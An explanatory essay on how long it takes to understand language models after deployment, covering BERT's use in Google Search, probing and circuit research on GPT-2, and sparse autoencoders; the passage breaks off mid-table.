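# The lag between deploying language models and understanding how they work inside

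## What counts as deploying a model, and what counts as understanding it?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to belong in a given text or to come next. Chat assistants, translation tools and programming aids run on such models. By early 2026, at least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies that build the models can describe the building process in detail, but they can rarely explain how a finished model arrives at a particular answer. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

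Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. The understanding lag is the time between a model's mass deployment and the first published explanation of those workings. The lag could be months, years or still ongoing, depending heavily on what counts as deployment and what counts as an explanation.

### Why nobody writes the rules

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote. In Amodei's example, a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because somebody programmed that function. Nobody writes the equivalent instructions for a language model. Its developers choose a general design, collect a huge amount of text and set a simple goal, usually to predict the next word.

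Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how a model is trained. The model starts with random parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. A large model has billions or even trillions of them. The model receives a snippet of text and predicts the next word, and a separate algorithm nudges the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers then adjust the model in a second stage, called post-training, for instance by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. No one decides what a given parameter is for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need to design only the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Martin Wattenberg, a language model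 researcher at Harvard, compares the work to growing tomatoes, where the gardener waters and weeds without knowing how the plant works.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, explains it with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The model first turns each word into a list of numbers. These numbers, and all the others that the model computes while processing the sentence, are its activations. (Parameters stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations differ with every input.) To update the list for "bank", the model compares it with the lists for the other words and gives each word an attention score. The new list is then a weighted average:

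new list for "bank" = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here each v is a list of numbers computed from one word of the sentence, and each a is that word's share of the attention. If "river" has a large share, the numbers for "bank" move towards the riverside meaning and away from the financial one.

An attention head is a unit that carries out this comparison. Several heads work side by side in a layer, which combines their results, processes them further and passes the new lists to the next layer. Uszkoreit shows one head out of eight, between the fifth and sixth layers of a translation model, working on sentences in which "it" could refer to an animal or to a street. The head's attention shifted between the two nouns as the context changed. Such a picture may not amount to an explanation. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of research on Google's model BERT,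 reports that researchers dispute how much attention scores explain, partly because later calculations transform the numbers again.

### Four kinds of deployment

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. They count a company's internal use of a system as deployment. A narrower definition is more useful for discussing the lag: deploying a model means putting it to use for people outside the team that built it. This can happen in at least four ways.

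A model can be a component of a larger system. Google announced on 25 October 2019 that it was phasing a language model, BERT, into English-language searches in the United States, as Abril (2019) reported in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How*. People typed their queries as before and could miss the change, even though the search engine handled billions of queries a day, according to Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*.

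A developer can also sell access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) opened such a service in June 2020, at first to customers who requested access. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reports that nine months after the launch, more than 300 applications were using its model GPT-3, which was generating 4.5 billion words a day. People using those applications were using GPT-3 inside another company's product, where the model was hidden from them.

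A consumer chat product lets people use a model without going through another business. They can type anything, so the model receives a far wider range of inputs than it would through a search box or a specialised application.

In an agent, additional software lets the model plan, use tools and take actions, such as editing files or operating a website. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents. An agent's mistake may already have changed something by the time anyone reads about it, whereas a chat model's mistake is a bad piece of text, which a reader may catch.

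One model can pass through all four, and each gives a different starting date for the lag. For GPT-3, the lag could arguably start in June 2020, when the interface opened, or in some later month, when the applications built on it had reached a mass audience.

### Who can look inside

Explaining a model from its internals requires access to them. The usual terms for this access come from software testing, and Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define them for AI in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

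| Access | What an examiner can reach | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test questions; attempts to provoke harmful outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Searches for failures that use those probabilities as a guide |
| White-box | All parameters and activations, with the freedom to retrain the model | Interpretability research; stronger automated attacks; retraining that brings out dormant abilities |
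| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, in-house test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision during development |

Definitions of grey-box access, the middle category, vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to the logs, instructions and tool records that surround a model, but not to its internals. A company that builds a product on another company's model typically has this kind of access. The model's owner has white-box access, and a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations too.

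Understanding a model requires white-box access, but that access is far from sufficient. An examiner who has it can read every parameter and record every activation. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron, yet this access still does not let anyone predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### Three levels of understanding

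Level one, the most modest kind of understanding, is knowing what information a model contains. Researchers feed in many sentences, record the activations and train a small second model, called a probing classifier or probe, to identify a property such as each word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information. Rogers and colleagues collected many such findings about BERT, along with a warning from one of the research teams that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed even on activations that have no causal effect on the output. A probe also detects only the properties researchers thought to look for.

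Level two is tracing the mechanism of one behaviour. To do this, researchers have to alter an activation, or copy it from one run of the model into another, and observe how the output changes. In Amodei's example, a model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Activity corresponding to "Dallas" sets off activity for "Texas", which combines with activity for "capital" to produce "Austin". Interpretability researchers call such a chain of connected parts a circuit.

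*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires the chain to run continuously from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. Published circuits tend to fall short of this strict standard. Sharkey and colleagues note that a circuit may match a model's average behaviour on a task but match its behaviour on individual inputs badly, and that researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to study. When an experimenter switches off one part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its function, which makes the part look less important than it was. The field also has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about whether a given paper reached level two.

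Level three is knowing enough of the whole model to predict its behaviour in new situations. This follows the more demanding part of Sharkey and colleagues' definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a model's mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs. They also accept other practical uses of that knowledge, such as more precise control. For level three, the prediction has to come from the mechanisms rather than from a track record. A company that has watched a model answer a million questions can make good guesses about the next one, but those guesses are weakest when the situation is new.

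Nobody is close to this for a large model. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features, activation patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more. If he is right, Anthropic found about three per cent of Sonnet's features at best. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly concludes that the field's methods explain valuable fragments but do not add up to a holistic understanding.

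### A model that tracks its position without a coherent map

The difference between level one and level three is easiest to see when the right answer is known. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, but no map. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and a third on random routes.

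The models passed the usual tests of whether they had learned the city. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal. The shortest-route model found the true shortest path between unfamiliar pairs of points 97 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the models' activations identified the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained transformer. The models clearly succeeded at level one, because their activations contained information about the taxi's location.

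Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated the city consistently. Two routes that reach the same corner, with the same destination ahead, leave the same legal ways to continue, but the models' output often did not reflect this. On a score where a true map gets 1.00, the shortest-route model got 0.10. When the researchers reconstructed the street plan implied by the random-wanderings model's directions, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

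The incoherence mattered when the researchers forced occasional detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. With detours at 1 per cent of turns, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route model fell from 99 to 69 per cent. At 10 per cent, fewer than one journey in ten was valid, while the model trained on random wanderings was hardly affected. Yet the two models had fairly similar probe scores, 91 and 99 per cent, so an engineer could not have told from those scores which model could cope with a closed road.

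These are small models of a closed world with a known map, so the numbers do not carry over to a chat assistant. The consistency tests use only the models' outputs, so they exposed the fault through better behavioural testing and left its mechanism unexplained. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) still uses the benchmark, applying the location probe alongside the consistency tests.

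### Measuring the lag

With these terms in place, the understanding lag is a subtraction. For a model M and a level of understanding k:

lag(M, k) = date of the first published explanation of M at level k − date of M's mass deployment

A single model thus has up to three lags. A lag can be negative if researchers probe a freely available model before any product uses it. It can also be ongoing. If *Unboxing the Black Box* is right about the state of the field in November 2025, GPT-3's level-three lag had by then passed five years and was still growing.

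The lag is less exact than it looks, because explanations often concern a smaller or older model than the one in the product. Interpretability researchers have typically studied models below the frontier, according to Sharkey and colleagues, and GPT-2 has been a popular subject. If an explanation of a smaller, related model counts, the lag for the large model looks short, perhaps misleadingly so. The taxi experiments suggest caution about applying an explanation even to a closely related model. The models trained on varied shortest routes and on random walks had the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each, but behaved very differently when detours were introduced.

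Developers also keep adjusting their models after release, and a name like ChatGPT covers successive models, several of which may be in use at the same time. An explanation of one version may not hold for the next. Outsiders who want to check an explanation need continued access to the version it describes, even after newer ones have replaced it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) stress this need in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

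Companies may understand more than they publish, so a lag calculated from publication dates may overstate how long the developer itself took to understand the model. Casper and colleagues observe that some leading developers keep most details of their models private, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shares preliminary findings that its interpretability team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". A publication date is only the latest date by which somebody knew. The lag is a better measure of what everyone else could know, because customers and regulators cannot check an explanation they have never seen.

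## What did Google know about BERT when it put it into Search?

Google released BERT publicly a year before using it in Search. Anyone could download the parameters, record the activations and publish what they found, and Google's engineers could read the results. These conditions favoured a short lag between deploying the model and understanding it. By launch, Google had good evidence that BERT improved search results on average, but much weaker evidence about how it did so. Its engineers had designed Search with that weakness in mind.

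### From a public release to almost every English search

Google researchers introduced BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) in 2018. Rogers and colleagues describe two tasks used to train it. In the first, the model filled in randomly hidden words using the words on both sides, hence "bidirectional". In the second, it predicted whether two sentences were next to each other in the original text. To adapt this general-purpose model to a particular job, developers typically add one or more layers on top and continue training it on examples of that job, which is called fine-tuning.

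Google used BERT in Search mainly for ranking, which means scoring how well each page answers a query. Google internally called BERT in this role DeepRank, and it went live in October 2019, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *DeepRank Is Google's Codename For BERT* (2020). Google said in its launch post that BERT would help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. It also applied a BERT model to featured snippets, the extracts that appear above the ordinary results, in about two dozen countries. Some of the models needed so much computing power that Google served search results from its specialised AI processors for the first time.

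BERT then went from a tenth of American searches in English to nearly all searches in English within about a year. On 4 November 2020, after checking with Google, Search Engine Roundtable reported that DeepRank had gone live in "almost all queries" a couple of weeks earlier. Google wrote in *How AI powers great search results*, which dates from after May 2021, that BERT plays a critical role in "almost every English query", so the October 2020 figure is best read as covering English only.

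### What researchers had learned by 2020

Researchers soon reached level one, knowing what information the model contains. Tenney and colleagues (2019) trained probing classifiers on BERT's activations and could read off each word's part of speech, the phrases the words formed and the roles they played, such as who did something to whom. Hewitt and Manning (2019) found a mathematical transformation that recovered the grammatical links between words in a sentence. The survey by Rogers and colleagues covers these findings and many more like them. The earliest findings date from the year of the Search launch, so BERT's level-one lag was close to zero and may have been negative.

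It was less certain what the probes' results proved. Tenney's team pointed out that a probe can miss information that is there. A powerful probe may also learn to work out the property itself, in which case its success reveals little about BERT. Results also depended on the method. RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, did worse than BERT when researchers extracted grammatical trees in one way and better when they did it in another. Elazar and colleagues (2020) addressed the harder question of whether the model uses the information. They removed information about parts of speech from the activations, measured the effect on performance and concluded that BERT relies on this information to predict missing words.

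Clark and colleagues (2019) studied BERT's attention heads and sorted them by where their attention went. Some focused on the previous or next word, some on punctuation, and some on the markers inserted at the start of a text and between its segments. One head alone did about as well as a program with hand-written rules at identifying which earlier noun a word such as "it" referred to. But no single head captured the full grammatical structure of a sentence.

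Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) reported less encouraging results. They described five attention patterns, only one of which was varied enough to carry interesting linguistic information, and fewer than half of the heads showed it. Much of the remaining attention went to punctuation and the added markers. Clark's team hypothesized that a head attends to a marker as a way of doing nothing when its usual pattern does not apply. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues wrote that the function of the markers was still not well understood.

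In the dispute over how much attention explains, Clark's team argued that an attention weight has a clear meaning, since it states how heavily one word counts in the next list of numbers for another. Jain and Wallace, Serrano and Smith, and Wiegreffe and Pinter all published on the question in 2019 without settling it. Part of the difficulty is visible in the weighted average itself. Word i contributes aᵢvᵢ to the new list, so the size of its contribution is

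aᵢ × ‖vᵢ‖

where ‖vᵢ‖ measures how large the numbers in vᵢ are. Suppose that a full stop has an attention weight of 0.6 and a size of 0.1, while a noun has a weight of 0.2 and a size of 2. A diagram of attention weights would show a thick line to the full stop and a thin one to the noun, yet the noun contributes 0.4 and the full stop only 0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these products in BERT and found that the markers mattered less than their weights had suggested.

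Attention weights are even harder to interpret in later layers. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers, and after the first one the list for "river" already includes information from the words around it, so a weight in layer 12 refers to a mixture of words, not just one. Rogers and colleagues add that many papers illustrated attention with hand-picked examples, which in their view are not definitive evidence.

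Tests of BERT's outputs also showed that a good probe result guaranteed little about how the model would behave. Probes picked out the names of people and places from BERT's activations with high accuracy. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) replaced the names in a task about who or what a word refers to, 85 per cent of BERT's predictions changed. Forbes and colleagues (2019) found that BERT could state that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but could not infer from this that a house is bigger than a person.

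After reviewing more than 150 studies, Rogers and colleagues concluded that BERT clearly worked well but that it was "less clear why". One obstacle they named was the model's size, which limited how often researchers could retrain it or remove parts to see what changed. They added that people who do not know why a design works have few good hypotheses about how to improve it. All of this research was on public versions of BERT. Google had trained its ranking version further on search data that outsiders did not have, and training data can matter a great deal even when the design stays the same, as it did with the taxi models.

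### Did BERT register the word "no"?

Google's launch post gave the example of a query about parking on a hill with no curb. The company said its older systems had put too much weight on "curb" and ignored "no", so they returned advice about hills with a curb. It credited BERT with correcting this.

Ettinger (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Rogers and colleagues' summary, BERT did not "understand" negation, and its predictions stayed the same even when Ettinger shuffled the words of a sentence, cut it short or removed its subject and object.

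Both accounts could be accurate, because the tasks were different. A fill-in-the-blank test checks which words the general-purpose model rates as most likely. Someone who notices the "not" in "A robin is not a ___" will avoid "bird". But BERT was trained to supply the words that people had written, and "robin" and "bird" often occur together, so it may rate "bird" as likely with or without the "not".

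A ranking model takes a query and a page and returns a score. To get the parking query right, it only has to give a higher score to a page about hills without curbs. Such a page probably contains the words "no curb" or something similar. The model could produce the same improvement by matching that phrase to the query, which is easier than working out how "no" changes the meaning of a sentence. Google had also fine-tuned the model on queries, clicks and human ratings. This training rewarded the model for taking a small word into account wherever that word had made the difference between a good result and a bad one.

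The findings on word order can be reconciled in a similar way. Pandu Nayak, who runs Google's search quality team, later explained the advantage of transformers with the sentences "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", which Google's earlier ranking model treated alike. A transformer can represent the difference even though not every task requires it. Rogers and colleagues thought the likelier explanation of Ettinger's results was that BERT may have learned a good deal of grammar that it does not have to rely on.

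Google's example is weaker evidence than Ettinger's test, which was designed to isolate negation. Google selected a few illustrations from its evaluation and gave no figure for how often BERT handled a "no" correctly. It did admit some failures. For the query "what state is south of Nebraska", BERT's best guess was a community called South Nebraska. A more convincing test would be to delete the "no" from thousands of queries and record how often the ranking changed. Researchers ran similar tests on other language products in 2020 with a method called CheckList. Finding out whether the model was processing negation or matching phrases would have required experiments on its activations.

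### How Google tested BERT

Google judged BERT as it judged other changes to Search, by comparing results with and without it. Much of the public detail about this process comes from a lawsuit in which the US government accused Google of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Nayak testified for Google's defence on 18 October 2023. Alba and Nylen (2023) reported in *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* that Google was arguing its search engine was better because of investment in people and technology, not because it had more user data than its rivals. A witness supporting that argument has an obvious reason to emphasise careful testing and skilled engineering. Google's public statements from 2019 and 2020 provide some check on the testimony, as do internal documents from before the trial that the government's lawyer read out in court.

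*How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (Sullivan, 2020) describes the basic procedure for testing changes to Search. Google's public liaison for Search wrote it a few months after the BERT launch. Google draws a sample of queries, perhaps a few hundred. For each query, human raters see two pages of results, one from the current search engine and one from the proposed version. They judge how well each result meets the likely need behind the query and how trustworthy its source is. For "carrot cake recipe", a rater might consider whether the instructions are clear and look up whether the author has any baking credentials. Google had more than 10,000 raters at the time, and all of them had studied a rulebook of over 160 pages and taken a test on it. Google uses their ratings in aggregate to decide whether a change is an improvement, not to move particular pages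 up or down.

The aggregate is called the IS score, for "information satisfaction", and runs from 0 to 100. Nayak told the court that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point, and that Google led Microsoft's Bing by around three to four points, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). He called DeepRank the largest single improvement to Search since 2015 but did not say how many points it added.

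Google also runs live experiments, showing the changed results to a small share of users and observing what they click. In total, it runs many tests each year.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 595,429 | more than 383,605 |
| Side-by-side experiments with raters | 44,155 | 62,937 |
| Live experiments | 15,096 | more than 17,000 |
| Changes launched | 3,234 | more than 3,600 |

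The 2018 figures are from Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2019), which quotes the company, and the 2019 figures are from Sullivan. Both sets cover every kind of change to Search, and BERT was only one of the 2019 launches.

The first row is less impressive than it looks because this kind of test needs few new ratings. Nayak explained the procedure under cross-examination (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google keeps a standing set of, for example, 15,000 queries whose results raters have already scored, and an engineer runs the changed system on that set. Most results are the same as before or only in a different order, so raters need to score only the new ones. When the judge asked what a figure of 616,386 on one chart counted, Nayak answered "Experiments" and added that people run a lot of them because they are easy to run. Side-by-side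 experiments require fresh human judgements and are therefore much rarer.

An average over 15,000 queries can show a broad improvement but is poor at detecting rare faults. If a fault affects one query in 100,000, the chance that a random set of 15,000 contains no such query is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. At a billion searches a day, the same fault would spoil 10,000 searches. By Google's count, 15 per cent of each day's searches are queries it has never seen before.

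Google's engineers knew of other limits. In court, the government's lawyer read from the slides of a 2019 internal training session called "Zero to BERT in 60 minutes". One slide, headed "Rapid progress is straining evaluation", included the warning that "performance that rocks metrics may not impress users". A user may have years of experience with a topic, according to the slide, while a rater has only a few minutes to grasp it. Internal documents from 2018 and 2021 list further weaknesses, according to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*. For instance, raters may not understand technical queries and tend to undervalue fresh results.

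These weaknesses mattered more for DeepRank than for older systems, because Google used the raters' scores to train the model as well as to test it. According to an internal newsletter, DeepRank could learn the language understanding and common sense "that raters rely on to guesstimate relevance". If raters consistently misjudge some type of query, a model trained on their scores may learn to make the same mistake, which will then count as a success in the IS score.

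Clicks offer a partly independent check, but Google trusted them less. Nayak testified that live experiments can be "extremely misleading" because users click on sensational headlines even when the pages are poor. When Google demoted such pages, its live experiment results tended to look slightly worse. Google also tried to confirm that IS measured something of value to users. In one study, its analysts found that use of Search rose roughly linearly with IS over the range they tested, but they cautioned that this might not hold for much larger changes.

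This is strong evidence that BERT made Search better on average, even allowing for the source. But it all comes from behavioural testing, which doesn't require anyone to know why one page scored higher than another.

### One signal among many

For about a decade, Google had insisted on understanding in detail how its ranking system worked, a policy Nayak described to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia as a "deeply philosophical position". From 2004, when he joined, until 2014, engineers wrote most of the ranking formulas by hand so that "when things went wrong, which they reliably did", they could trace the failure to its cause and fix it. The policy changed in 2015 with RankBrain, Google's first ranking system to use deep learning, the family of methods that includes language models.

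Google kept part of the old policy by limiting what the new models could decide. Out of trillions of pages on the web, Google stored hundreds of billions in its index. For a given query it retrieved tens of thousands of these, then used comparatively simple formulas to cut them to several hundred. Most of the deep learning systems only adjusted the scores of the pages that remained, though one, RankEmbed BERT, also retrieved some additional pages. Even at this final stage, Google balanced a model's output against other signals, such as the quality of the page. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that this preserved "a modicum of control" and some ability to understand the ranking.

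The best support for this account is an internal presentation from 2019, the year BERT entered Search and before the lawsuit began. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia transcript, the government's lawyer read out a slide on which Google staff had asked whether they were turning ranking over entirely to deep learning. The answer was no, and the reason on the slide was "Still a black box, various protections to limit model". Nayak agreed on the stand that handing everything to such a system would be risky because it "makes it very hard to control".

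Google also had reasons other than opacity for restraint. According to the same slide, deep learning did not scale as well as traditional data mining. BERT was expensive to train and, according to the training slides on it, could not replace the systems that memorise what users have clicked on. Google might well have kept DeepRank in a supporting role for a while even if its engineers had understood it perfectly.

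Notes from two calls in early 2025 show in more detail how the signals fit together. An outside expert, James Allan, spoke to Google engineers with Google's lawyers present, and the notes later became exhibits in the same case. In the first call, Nayak opened an internal debugging tool and typed in a query, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). The tool listed ten results, with a total score for each and the separate scores that made it up. Each of these top-level signals combines several raw signals in a simple formula:

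top-level signal = w₁ log s₁ + w₂ log s₂ + … + wₙ log sₙ

Here each s is a raw signal and each w is its weight. Google designs the signals so that an increase in one always moves a page's ranking in the same direction. An engineer who wants to know why page A ranked above page B can compare their scores one by one.

Engineers can usually also explain the individual signals. Hyung-Jin Kim, a long-serving search engineer, covered this in the second call, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) records. Almost every signal apart from RankBrain and DeepRank was "hand-crafted", he said. Engineers study the data, choose a curve and set its threshold. One common choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any measurement x into a score between 0 and 1:

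score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

The score reaches one half when x equals the threshold t, and k determines how steeply the curve rises. If x were the time visitors spend on a page and very short visits were earning too much credit, an engineer could raise t. Kim explained that Google worked this way because "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

DeepRank has no such threshold to adjust. An engineer can see how much it contributed to a page's total and can reduce its influence, but the debugging tool cannot show why the model gave that page a high number. In court, Nayak was confident that DeepRank had learned something about language and the world, but conceded that he would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement" of what. Four years after the launch, the head of search quality could control the model's role but had no level-two or level-three explanation of its behaviour.

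Google has since tried to narrow this gap. Kim mentioned a system called eDeepRank, which is meant to split signals based on language models into components "to make them more transparent", though he knew few of the details. Nayak's call suggests how this might work. Google found that it could break DeepRank's output down into signals resembling its traditional ones, and that combining these predicted signals with the traditional ones gave better results. An engineer would then have several numbers with familiar meanings instead of one unexplained number, and could see which of them caused a bad result. This would help anyone trying to repair the system, but it would not trace how the model's internals produce each component.

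The call notes deserve at least as much caution as the testimony. By 2025 the dispute was over remedies, including how much data Google would have to share with competitors, and both engineers stressed how easily a rival could use such data to copy Google's work. That argument is more persuasive if people spent years crafting the signals. Kim's claim that almost all of them are hand-crafted may be true, but the number of signals is a poor guide to their relative influence. A single opaque signal could decide the order of the top results if it carries enough weight, and the public versions of the documents do not show the weights.

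DeepRank's influence seems to have grown. In 2019 Google's staff described RankBrain and DeepRank as having complementary strengths. By 2023, according to Nayak, DeepRank was taking over more and more of RankBrain's work. In January 2025 he told Allan that Google was rethinking its search engine "from the ground-up", with language models more prominent. The 2019 protections depended on the model adjusting the output of a system that engineers understood, so they would be less effective in a search engine built around the model itself.

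## How long did it take to explain the models that came after BERT?

Researchers took almost four years to produce a first partial explanation of GPT-2, but only a few months for models released in 2024. These explanations cover single behaviours or lists of concepts. No one has published an explanation of any of these models as a whole, not even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards and free to download.

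| Model | Public release | First substantial account | Lag | What the account covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | February 2019 | November 2022 | 3 years 9 months | How the model completes one type of sentence |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 June 2024 | 15 months | 16 million features at one point in the model |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4 March 2024 | 21 May 2024 | 11 weeks | Up to 34 million features at one point in the model |
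| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 27 March 2025 | 5 months | Partial chains of features on selected prompts |

Each lag is measured from the model's public release. GPT-2 was more a download for researchers and programmers than a consumer product, so its figure is only loosely a lag. Choosing the first substantial account also takes some judgement, because researchers had published narrower findings about GPT models before November 2022. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) believed their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, was the most detailed attempt until then to trace a language model's behaviour from input to output.

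### How GPT-2 picks the right name

Most readers would continue the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and GPT-2 small usually does too. On 100,000 such generated sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. A person could solve it by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice and writing down the one left. Wang's team wanted to know whether the model does something similar, and which of its 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) are involved.

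They scored the model by the difference between the two names' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, which means the model gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

To find the heads that matter, the researchers swapped activations between runs. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one head's output with what the same head produces for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the score dropped sharply, the head had been carrying information that the task needs. The researchers limited each swap to particular connections, so that they could separate a head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads. They began with the heads closest to the output and worked backwards. In the order in which the model computes it, the mechanism runs as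 follows:

1. At the second "John", several heads register that the name has appeared before, and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, four heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John". The signal consists partly of the name, but the position of the first "John" has more effect.
3. Three more heads, the "name movers", then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

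The team tested the copying separately by simulating a name mover attending to a single name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The team then switched off all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the score fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying, and the team added eight of these backups to the circuit. Two more heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

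Wang and colleagues also set out tests that a circuit should pass. F is the average score, M is the full model, and C is the circuit alone, with every head outside it fixed at its average output. K is any set of heads in the circuit.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit by itself achieved 87 per cent of the model's score. But a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms working side by side, and researchers find only one. Their circuit would be perfectly faithful. They would discover the omission only by removing that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, because the model would still work and the circuit would not. Incompleteness measures the difference between their scores after the same parts are removed from both.

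The circuit did well when the team removed heads at random or a whole group at a time. But when they searched for the sets of heads on which it would do worst, they found some with an incompleteness of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score. Removing those heads affected the model very differently from the circuit meant to explain it. A smaller circuit without the backup heads had an even lower faithfulness gap, 0.1, but was easier to prove incomplete.

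The explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting repeated names, repeating the right name too should make it choose the wrong one more often. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When they added an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Level three requires this kind of prediction, though this one covered only one type of sentence. Wang's team conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

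Much of the model remained unexplained even for this task. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component that processes each word's list of numbers separately. Switching off every MLP after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task, but the team did not investigate what the MLPs contribute. They also did not know why the four steering heads attend where they do. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested that its behaviour was more complicated. More than three years later, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the same task in the same small model to study how its failures differ from its successes. It reported that the model got about 80 per cent of prompts right, a figure that is probably this low because the paper counts any answer other than the correct name as a failure.

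### Superposition, and how an autoencoder undoes it

Attention heads are large units, and knowing that one of them copies names does not reveal which concepts a model is working with. A single activation is a smaller unit, but it tends to respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to match to one concept. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has activations. Under this explanation, each concept has a direction, which is a particular pattern across many activations.

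A toy model with two activations shows how this can work. Suppose that it has to represent three concepts, and gives them directions 120 degrees apart:

bridge = (1, 0)

music = (−0.5, 0.87)

law = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about a bridge produces the activations (2, 0). A later part of the model measures how strongly each concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and adding the results. Bridge scores 2, while music and law each score −1, which the model can treat as absent. The model can therefore represent three concepts with two numbers, but the first activation is hard to interpret on its own because all three concepts change it.

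The scheme works only if few concepts are present at once. A text about both bridges and law would produce (1, −1.74), and each concept would score about 1 instead of 2. If all three concepts were equally present, the activations would cancel out to (0, 0). A real model has much longer lists of activations, which leave room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the concepts interfere less with one another.

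Researchers who see only the activations have to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that they train for this purpose. It takes a list of activations x and computes a strength f for each feature, setting negative values to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original list by adding up the features' directions d:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

(Real versions add a constant.) Training adjusts the directions and the rule for computing the strengths so as to minimise a loss, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give in its simplest form:

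loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second charges the autoencoder for using features, at a price λ that the researchers choose. For the toy activations (2, 0) and a price of 0.1, different descriptions have these losses:

| Description | Error | Price of features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
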